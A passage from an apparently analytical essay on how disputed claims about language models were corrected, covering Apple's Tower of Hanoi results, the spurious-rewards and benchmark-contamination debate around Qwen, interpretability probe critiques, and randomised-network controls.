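A sudden fall in accuracy doesn't have to mean that a model's reasoning breaks down at a particular size. Apple's grading required every move to be legal, so the formula $p^L$ from the dispute over emergent abilities gives a rough success rate here too, with $p$ as the chance of getting a move right and $L=2^N-1$ moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the exponent. DeepSeek-R1's score of 18.2% on 8 disks corresponds to $p\approx 0.9933$, or one error in about 150 moves. The same error rate would give these scores at other sizes:

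| Disks | Moves | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A model with this error rate would fail all 25 attempts at 9 disks more than 40% of the time, and 9 disks is where R1 collapsed. So a constant rate of small errors can produce what looks like a threshold without any change in how the model reasons. The comment uses the same formula to make a different argument, that models can recognise and adapt to their limits.

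Shojaee and colleagues considered the related objection that failures come from the randomness with which models usually choose each token. They ran R1 at *temperature zero*, where the model always picks the most probable token. R1 then failed at 8 disks instead of 9, and in Blocks World at 4 blocks instead of 30. They also report that the collapse came at roughly the same points with and without randomness, which is hard to reconcile with the change from 30 blocks to 4. Randomness evidently wasn't the cause and even seems to have helped. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so this experiment doesn't test whether small errors accumulate.

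Stepwise prompting doesn't test it either. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the list of moves across short requests, but the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi still counted as solved only if all 255 moves were right.

Some of Apple's other results don't fit a constant error rate. A constant rate wouldn't depend on the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. The calculation also doesn't explain the results for River Crossing with three pairs. A model that fails in the first four moves of an 11-move solution has a problem with the rules or with planning rather than the number of steps.

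The experiment with the algorithm in the prompt is evidence of a limit on models' ability to execute an algorithm, but only for one of its two puzzles. For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers supplied a recursive procedure that determines every move, and it didn't help. For Checker Jumping, they supplied a search procedure that tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. Shojaee and colleagues count both as cases in which the model only had to carry out prescribed steps, but a model following the Checker Jumping procedure still has to search, and may have to explore many dead ends before it finds a 24-move solution for four checkers of each colour.

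### Which parts of the claim stand

Reasoning models of early 2025 failed at Tower of Hanoi well before they reached their output limits, and a second group found a similar failure in a different model. This is the best-supported part of Apple's claim. A computer program can solve the 8-disk puzzle without error, so a model that makes a mistake every hundred moves or so has a limitation, even if it has learned the method.

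The River Crossing results support a narrower claim than the original one. The results for six or more pairs provide no evidence about the models. The models Apple tested did fail at three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with a boat for two, so those failures don't show a limit of reasoning models in general. The observation that reasoning gets shorter near the point of failure has held up, but the cause is still unclear.

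The evidence is weakest for the claim that made the paper famous, that the models face "fundamental" barriers. Shojaee and colleagues tested a few models at one point in time, and those models' failures at 8 disks could reflect either a permanent barrier or an error rate that later training could reduce. Halving R1's error rate, for example, would raise its predicted score on 8 disks from 18% to about 43% and move the apparent threshold up by one disk. A tenfold reduction would move it up by a little more than three.

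These measurements all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show the puzzle size at which the leading models of 2026 fail without tools. In *One bad apple*, a blogger writing as 0x4d44 gave Apple's prompt for 15 disks to a Claude model that could run code, but didn't say which version. The model noted that a list of 32,767 moves would be extremely long, then wrote and ran a program that generated the moves and saved them to a file. This is one anecdote, but it shows why a score on the original test now depends heavily on whether the researcher lets the model use a computer.

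## Whether random rewards can improve a model's mathematics

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because they suspected that reasoning models had been trained on the questions in the usual mathematics benchmarks. The same suspicion became central to another dispute that summer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards given at random, and its score on a popular mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

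The paper appeared on 12 June 2025, but the result was public by 1 June, when a blogger published a summary also called *Spurious Rewards* (2025). In July, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had memorised much of the benchmark and that the random rewards only helped it retrieve the answers.

### How a checker trains a model

Developers train many reasoning models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key and gives it a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. The method suits mathematics because a program can check the final answers.

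Shao and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

In this study the model wrote 16 answers per question. If 4 of them are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative advantage.

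When a coin toss decides the reward, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so training shouldn't push the model in any particular direction. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalised ones will be correct too.

### The initial claim: gains without a useful reward

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba built for mathematics and which has 7 billion weights. It started with a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. Shao and colleagues trained it on other problems with five kinds of reward:

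| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Random or incorrect rewards did little to improve Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore warned that results on Qwen models might not hold for other models. Several recent papers had reported large gains from very little supervision, mostly on Qwen. When Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on other models, the gains usually disappeared.

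In the first paper, random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, written after the cutoff date of every model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. These results already suggested that the gains depended on older questions.

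Shao and colleagues suggested that training with random rewards brings out abilities the model already had, rather than teaching it mathematics. They focused on one behavior, which they call *code reasoning*. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers and then made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

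This habit can explain only part of the gain. If the model had switched to code for every question without getting better at either kind of answer, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Making it start every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised the score by 15.0 points. Shao and colleagues also tried withholding the reward from any answer that contained "python". The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues describe code reasoning as a case study rather than a complete explanation, and mention that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

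### Why clipping might favour old habits

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards could strengthen a habit because of *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm generates a batch of answers and then updates the weights several times before generating new ones. Clipping keeps these updates from changing the model too much at once.

Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage. For each token, training tries to increase

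$$\min\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\}$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely brings no further benefit, so the upward push stops. Once a penalised token has become 20% less likely, the downward push stops.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average as long as the token stays within these limits. Above the upper limit, only downward pushes remain. Below the lower limit, only upward ones do. The limits are percentages, so the range is much narrower for rare tokens:

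| Probability before the updates | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 never reaches its upper limit, because that limit is above 1, but training pushes a token that starts at 0.02 back down as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write, so whether the model improves depends on whether those habits are useful.

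Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by turning clipping off, and found no robust improvement from random rewards. However, two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which weakens the comparison. When they removed the clipping term and kept the number of updates the same, the results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. They left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation with more confidence, and write that random rewards can give Qwen large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

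### The follow-up: a memorised benchmark

Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains on MATH-500 and then looked for contamination in Qwen's training data. Alibaba had not published the data, so the researchers gave each model the first part of a problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

One MATH-500 problem asks for how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening words, which mention neither $2^{24}$ nor powers, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question about divisors. These are the shares of problems, in per cent, that two models completed exactly after reading the first 60%:

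| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill can't explain this, because it doesn't reveal the missing part of a question. Qwen's score fell to zero on the two newest benchmarks, which makes it very likely that its training data included much of MATH-500. This drop also matches the first paper's results, where random rewards helped much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

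But a model may have seen a test during training and still have improved on it for another reason. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. The problems combine whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes, and take between 1 and 20 steps. In the training experiments, they used 700 problems of a given length to train the model and 300 to test it.

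The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would rarely earn a point for an exact match. Wu and colleagues replaced the correct 0-or-1 reward with a graded one. For a model's answer $a$ and the right answer $b$, it is

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model writes 8,500, it loses the full 0.5 for the absolute error but only about 0.005 for the relative error, so it still gets 0.495.

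With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems with 5 and 10 steps and beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random and incorrect rewards made training unstable and brought small gains at most, which faded when the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Rewarding wrong answers more than right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

### What the new arithmetic can and can't settle

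The arithmetic test is a strong control for checking whether random rewards improve mathematical ability in general. The model, the algorithm and the random rewards stayed the same, but the model could no longer rely on remembered answers. Random rewards didn't help on this test, so the gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence of a general improvement.

Wu and colleagues also say that the test rules out the model's strong mathematical ability as the explanation and points directly to contamination. That doesn't follow, because the new test differs from MATH-500 in more than its age. MATH-500 consists of problems in words and symbols that take some insight, while the new test requires long calculations with awkward numbers, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 may be useless on the new test. Shao and colleagues had already argued that random rewards help only when the model has a suitable habit, and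 their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic result.

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens. They argue that it strengthens memorised answers on MATH-500 because the model gives those answers a high probability. On 10-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and clipping has little effect at that level. But a model can be confident either because it remembers the answer or because it knows how to solve the problem, so a fair comparison would need new problems on which Qwen is as confident as it is on MATH-500.

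Shao and colleagues also report some evidence against simple recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, which would have made memorised answers wrong. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problem as a different story. This suggests that the model had memorised familiar types of problem along with a method for solving them.

### A starting score that was too low

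A gain also depends on the score before training, which can be misleadingly low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a *base model*, trained to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. Wu and colleagues found that it did much worse on MATH-500 when they put the questions in Qwen's official chat format. Training raised its score in that format to about what it had scored without the format before training, so they concluded that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. The version that Alibaba had already trained for conversation gained very little.

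Shao and colleagues documented the same sensitivity themselves. In a companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they describe an irrelevant prompt that raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, with no training at all. Their paper mentions one made of meaningless placeholder text. Assuming that the post used the same starting score of 49.4%, the baselines compare as follows:

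| Condition | Score | Gain over default prompt | Gain over irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 49.4 | – | – |
| Irrelevant prompt | 68.8 | 19.4 | – |
| Random rewards | 70.8 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Correct rewards | 78.5 | 29.1 | 9.7 |

The gain from random rewards almost disappears when measured against the higher baseline, while about a third of the gain from correct rewards remains. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the researchers chose this prompt for its large effect. But it shows that a few words in the prompt can produce most of the improvement that came from 300 steps of training on random rewards. In both cases, the model could already solve the extra problems in some sense, but the default prompt hid that ability.

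Others doubt that the gain is reliable. A 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues attributes the gain to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### Model strength as a third explanation

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues published results on clipping that contradicted those of Shao and colleagues. Across repeated training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved with clipping off and could decline with it on. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. They calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

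The repeated runs are better evidence than the calculation, which compares the sizes of the two parts but ignores their directions. Under random rewards, the ordinary pushes point in random directions and largely cancel, so their sum grows roughly like $\sqrt n$ over $n$ updates. The sum of pushes that always point the same way grows like $n$, so a steady push one-seventeenth as large would catch up after about $17^2$, or 290, updates. The correction from clipping may not be that steady, but its small size doesn't show that it is harmless.

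Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help when a model already gets most of the training problems right. They found gains in QwQ-32B, a larger Qwen reasoning model, and in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without clipping, the Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down at around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, and neither did the 7B model when trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions.

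Their theory is less convincing than these experiments. If $n$ of a model's $G$ answers are correct, the total advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) that correct answers should receive is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose this amount on average, and that the loss shrinks as a model goes from getting half its answers right to getting nearly all of them right. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. In both cases this is the entire useful signal, so what remains is zero on average. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain from correct rewards. The formula helps explain why training is more stable for strong models, but not why their scores rise.

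The results also don't rule out contamination as an explanation. Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, but that the small Qwen model is potentially contaminated too and didn't improve. This suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain, though it may still be necessary for a large one.

### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

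In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for memorised answers in the model's activations. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had released after training it with misleading rewards. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but a lower probability to the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that Qwen was learning a shortcut from the question to a memorised answer while becoming worse at modelling text.

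They then copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to find where the improvement came from. Copies from layers up to about 20 restored many of the correct answers, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Nothing similar happened in Llama. They could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

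These interventions show that the trained model relies on certain layers, but the label "memorised" came from how the researchers chose their examples. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model solved by switching to Python would also meet this condition. Llama and OLMo aren't ideal controls either, since they neither memorised the benchmark nor gained from random rewards.

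Minerva Math fits the memorisation account badly. Yan and colleagues chose it and MATH-500 to study contamination because scores on these two benchmarks changed the most after training. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen could complete only 0.4% of the Minerva Math problems, hardly more than on the newest benchmarks. The model may have memorised solutions without the exact wording of the questions, but on the available evidence, it can make large gains on a benchmark it can't recite.

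Qwen also made small gains on LiveMathBench, which was too new for it to have memorised. It improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, which is close to Shao and colleagues' original explanation.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In their October 2026 survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and call the question open. The studies are hard to compare because they used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also partly compatible. Random rewards could change a model through clipping, and that change could make it rely more on memorised answers or useful habits. Wu and colleagues combine clipping with memorised answers, and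 Shao and colleagues combine it with habits.

A decisive experiment would control what the model had seen. Researchers could take a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and continue its training on mathematics until it was about as good as Qwen. The added data would include half of a new benchmark, with solutions, and leave out the other half. They would then train several copies with random rewards, with clipping on and off but the same number of updates, and measure each gain from the model's best prompt. The explanations make different predictions:

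| Explanation | Half the model has seen | Half it hasn't seen | With clipping off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens useful habits | Gain | Similar gain | No consistent gain |
| Clipping brings out memorised answers | Gain | Little or no gain | No consistent gain |
| The model is already strong | Gain | Similar gain | Gain remains |

Repeating the experiment with a weaker model would test the last explanation further, because if it is right, the gain should shrink on both halves. An easier test would use the models that Shao and colleagues released. If these models' advantage over the original Qwen disappeared on MATH-500 problems with changed numbers, memorised answers would be the likely cause. If it remained, habits or general strength would be more plausible.

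Contamination of Qwen with MATH-500 is well established, but how much of the gain it explains will remain unknown until someone runs such a test. The problem affects far more than this one result. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 46 studies that trained a model with automatically computed rewards, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3 series.

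The survey recommends testing several families of models on questions newer than the models and comparing every new reward with a random one. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, published in 2026, gives similar advice. The random reward would serve as a control, and a new training method would have to clearly outperform it on the same model.

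## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The follow-ups took anywhere from a few days to 27 months. Here are the seven cases in order of lag:

| Case | Initial claim | First follow-up | Lag | Fault alleged | Public at the time | Original authors | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle collapse | June 2025 | 10 June 2025 | Under 10 days | Output limit, unsolvable puzzles | Prompts; most models through an interface | Revised their paper | Tower of Hanoi failures stand, cause unclear |
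| Theory of mind | 4 Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | About 2 weeks | No true-belief stories in the scored test | Stories; model through an interface | Replied and revised the test | Claim about GPT-3.5 fails, newer models disputed |
| Random rewards | By 1 June 2025 | July 2025 | 1–2 months | Benchmark in the training data | Weights and code, but not Qwen's training data | Revised their paper | Contamination well established, its share of the gain unknown |
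| Truth probe | Dec 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months (12 to the main critique) | Loss fits any yes-or-no feature | Models, code, test data | One commented on the main critique | Original explanation fails, number of truth-like features unknown |
| Othello board | Oct 2022 | March 2023 | 5 months | Probe labelled by colour, not owner | Weights, code, data | One co-wrote the follow-up paper | Linear encoding well supported |
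| Emergent abilities | June 2022 | April 2023 | 10 months | Metrics turned gradual gains into jumps | Some models through an interface, many test scores | One replied in a blog post | Some jumps explained, others not |
| Manhattan map | June 2024 | Sept 2026 | 27 months | Bad routes taken as proof of a bad map | Weights, training routes | No public reply found | Follow-up not yet checked independently |

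Two of these lags depend on which events are used to measure them. Huben raised a doubt about the truth probe in the month it appeared but didn't test it, so the table counts Roger's experiments as the first follow-up. The lag for random rewards starts from the first public account of the result, which came before the paper.

### The faults and how to find them cheaply

The Othello probe targeted the wrong variable. Li and colleagues could have found this by training one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Such probes are easy to train. A linear probe for the whole board has $512\times3\times64=98{,}304$ weights, less than half a per cent of the 25 million that Singh and colleagues give for the network, and Nanda and colleagues report that theirs converged after about 100,000 training samples. The result is also easy to repeat. In October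 2023, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reported accuracies for the "mine" and "yours" labels that match those of Nanda and colleagues to within 0.1 percentage points at every depth.

In the truth and Manhattan cases, the method didn't identify its target, because something else could have produced the same score. Researchers can test for this by choosing a specific alternative and seeing whether the method can distinguish it from the target. For the truth probe, they can add an irrelevant word to half the questions and check whether the probe detects that word instead of truth.

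For the taxi network, the rival explanation was a good map with poor localisation. The first paper had already trained a probe that read the taxi's position, and could have applied it to the rides that produced the tangled drawing. Beckmann and colleagues could still read the position correctly 99% of the time on such rides. A similar result in the first paper wouldn't have proved that the network had a map of the streets, but it would have cast doubt on the drawing.

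A comparison between two networks trained on random walks adds to that doubt, since better routes evidently don't require a better map. The smaller network stayed on the streets in 96.7% of stress rides, compared with 91.5% for the larger. But the edit that moves the taxi to another intersection worked in most scenes for 88.5% of intersections in the smaller network and 94.0% in the larger.

When a metric may be distorting a trend, researchers can score the outputs they already have with a second metric. They should also calculate what a model with no relevant knowledge would score, since the Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge.

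The theory-of-mind test lacked controls in which the character's belief was true. Kosinski had already written two such stories as illustrations, and writing one for each of the 40 tasks would have taken modest effort. The random-rewards study had a similar gap. The researchers knew that prompts could change the starting score, but they measured the headline gain from the default prompt's score instead of the score with the best prompt they had found.

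Apple's unsolvable puzzles were defective test items that a small program could have detected. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most $2^{13}=8{,}192$ arrangements. A computer can search them all in well under a second, and Apple already had a simulator that checked moves.

Contamination is harder to rule out when the training data are secret. But researchers can check for it without training a model, either by asking an existing model to complete truncated test questions, as Wu and colleagues did, or by comparing its scores on old and new tests.

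Another easy check is to repeat the analysis on a second model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. On a laptop, he studied attention heads that focus on the previous token in 36 small language models, with nine random seeds at each of four sizes. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, but their position in the network varied more, so a finding may carry over only in part. Testing other models helped in two of the seven cases. Tests on Llama and OLMo showed that the gains from random rewards were specific to Qwen, and Gemini solved a version of River Crossing that the models in Apple's study had failed.

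All of these checks look more obvious now than they would have before publication, when the authors would have had to choose among dozens of possible checks. In several cases, though, the authors needed to give more weight to results already in their first paper rather than run another experiment. The truth-probe paper reported that a method without the logical loss did almost as well. The emergence paper showed losses falling smoothly while scores stayed flat, and the random-rewards paper reported much smaller gains on a newer competition.

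### What a randomised network can reveal

A more general safeguard comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains so many measurements that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for such chance matches.

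*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test for neural networks. Researchers run their whole analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for, such as a network of the same design with random weights. If the analysis still finds the mechanism, the original finding is suspect.

To turn this into a statistical test, they randomise the network $B$ times and count the number $k$ of random versions that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well, is

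$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p=1/21\approx0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If three match it, $p=4/21\approx0.19$, and the finding fails the test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Randomised layers probably preserve enough information about a review's words to reveal much of its sentiment. The trained model may still compute sentiment, but the probes' accuracy is not evidence that it does.

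Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model, Pythia-160m. Probes on the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, already gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect prediction. When random layers processed these vectors, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was statistically clear. Most of the geography that the probes found was therefore already in the word vectors. Beckmann and colleagues ran a similar control on the taxi network and found a much larger difference, with an $R^2$ for latitude of 0.988 in the trained network and 0.534 in a random one.

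These tests take little compute because they don't require retraining the model. Researchers can also randomise only some of its layers, shuffle the labels, or rotate the activations, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

Comparison with a randomised network would probably not have revealed any of the seven faults. Li and colleagues ran this control, and their trained network clearly beat the random one, but the probe's labels were still wrong. A random network would presumably have scored near chance with the truth probe and on the theory-of-mind stories, so both findings would have passed the control. It would also have shown no sudden rise in ability and no gain from random rewards, so the comparison would not have exposed the problem with the metric or the contamination.

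Other statistical checks would have caught more errors. Roger's random probes suggested that the truth probe's loss contributed less than it seemed to, and error bars would have shown that a model that scores zero on a short test may still have some skill. Random rewards are a kind of dead-salmon test for training methods, though they couldn't explain why Qwen improved.

A random network helps to detect false findings of an ability, but the puzzle and Manhattan papers reported that something was missing. Such claims call for a *positive control*, a system that is known to have the ability and should therefore pass the test. A perfect puzzle solver would have failed River Crossing with six pairs, which would have made the mistake obvious. A positive control for the Manhattan test would be harder to build, because it would need a good map and poor localisation.

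*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing the random-network test a low bar, because several explanations can fit the same evidence. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers switch off B, the output stays correct, so A seems to produce it. If they switch off A instead, B seems to produce it. Comparisons with random networks can't settle this, so researchers need a different test, such as setting each unit in turn to 1 while the input is 0. The output changes each time, which shows that the network uses both units. The banana experiment separated truth from a rival feature in a similar way.

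### What happened to the claims

In all seven cases, most of the original measurements held up. The critics usually reproduced or accepted them, but disputed how to interpret them. The main exception is River Crossing with six or more pairs, where the scores of zero were meaningless.

The clearest reversal is of the claim that Othello's board is encoded nonlinearly. Kosinski's revised test in effect reversed his conclusion about GPT-3.5, although he maintains that his conclusions haven't changed. The Manhattan follow-up would reverse a third claim if others confirm it, but only for the network trained on random walks.

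Follow-up studies narrowed the claims about emergent abilities, puzzles and the truth probe. The probe works on many ordinary questions, but not for the reason originally given. Follow-ups on the gain from random rewards mainly reinterpreted it, and researchers still disagree about which interpretation is right.

Several follow-ups also needed corrections, including the two fastest. Ullman's contained a stray space, but its main point survived. The comment on Apple's paper contained an error in its token estimate and lost one of its two main arguments. Speed may have contributed to these mistakes, but Schaeffer's later work also partly corrected his 2023 paper on emergence, which was a slower follow-up. Nanda's interventions, by contrast, held up in systematic tests.

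Even the Othello result leaves open what a linear probe's success shows about how a network represents a property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a linear probe can recover a property from two very different kinds of network. In one, the activations are little more than a linear function of the property. In the other, they contain many complicated functions of it, and a weighted sum of these happens to equal the property. If a network stores positions on a flat grid, for example, its activations could form a flat sheet or a curved surface, and a linear probe could read the coordinates from either.

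To tell the flat sheet from the curved surface, the paper also predicts the activations from the property. A linear prediction works well on the flat sheet but misses much of the variation on the curved surface. By this standard, accurate "mine" and "theirs" probes don't show that the board accounts for most of the Othello network's activations. Nanda's correction still holds, because it needed only the weaker claim that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the board, and the interventions show that the network uses the directions the probes found. But "linear" can describe prediction in either direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges similar care over what the presence of information in a network shows.

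### Why some follow-ups were fast

Public materials don't explain the order of the table, although Nanda credits them for his own speed. The two fastest follow-ups needed no weights, only the published paper or stories and an interface. The slowest follow-up concerned a network whose weights were public. In the three cases that required access to activations, researchers had suitable weights, yet the lags were 3, 5 and 27 months.

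Vafa and other colleagues later claimed that a network trained on planetary orbits had not learned the law of gravity. Vafa's group released the trained network in both cases, but this follow-up took about seven months, about a quarter as long as the earlier one. In it, Liu and colleagues agreed that the network's internal map of space was poor, though much better than a random network's, and showed that different training settings could produce a good map.

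The amount of work the decisive experiment took better fits the cases at the two ends of the table. The valid objection to Apple's puzzles needed only a short proof, and Ullman altered two stories, but the Manhattan follow-up had to explain the failures of a 48-layer network.

For the cases in between, the amount of work required explains much less of the delay. The core argument about metrics and emergence is a one-line formula, and the arithmetic test needed only access to GPT-3, but the paper appeared after ten months. The proof that the truth probe's loss fits any yes-or-no feature is also short, and it appeared after a year. Nanda's experiments took about 20 hours, but five months had passed. A demanding experiment probably does delay a follow-up, but even an easy one can be delayed until somebody has the right idea or decides to look. It is also easy to underestimate the work in hindsight,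 because we don't see the time a critic might have spent on wrong ideas.

The attention a paper gets may also affect how quickly critics respond, as the contrast between the Othello and taxi papers suggested. Apple's paper quickly started a public argument about whether models reason at all, which gave critics a reason to respond at once.

Seven selected cases can suggest a cause but can't establish one. Six were chosen because their follow-ups were fast, which leaves only one slow case for comparison. The selection also omits claims that nobody challenged, some of which may have had public weights and a decisive experiment that would have taken an afternoon.

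## How often striking claims are corrected, and how quickly

Nobody seems to have counted how many striking claims about language models later need correction, or how long the corrections take. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques of published papers is scarce in general. We can't estimate either figure from the seven cases, because the selection included only claims that someone had challenged. The nearest evidence concerns how many papers contain errors, how many results a second team can reproduce, and how often people still cite a paper after a critique.

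### Two different rates

Suppose a field publishes 100 striking claims, 30 of them are wrong, and follow-ups correct 12 of those 30 within a year. The field has then corrected 12% of its striking claims and 40% of its wrong ones. The 12% is how often a reader can expect a striking claim to be corrected within a year. The 40% measures how well the field catches its mistakes, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether science corrects itself.

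Researchers can measure the first rate by listing claims and searching for follow-ups. The second also requires the number of wrong claims, including those nobody has challenged, and the same 12 corrections are compatible with very different answers:

| Wrong claims among 100 | Corrected within a year | Share of wrong claims corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 60 | 12 | 20% |

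A low number of corrections can mean that few claims are wrong or that few people check. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of how many claims are wrong that doesn't depend on follow-ups, such as one based on testing randomly chosen claims. If researchers counted only the errors that follow-ups had exposed, they would conclude that the field catches every error.

If 3 of the 12 apparent corrections were themselves mistaken, the field would have corrected only 9 of its 30 wrong claims, or 30%.

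### How many papers contain errors

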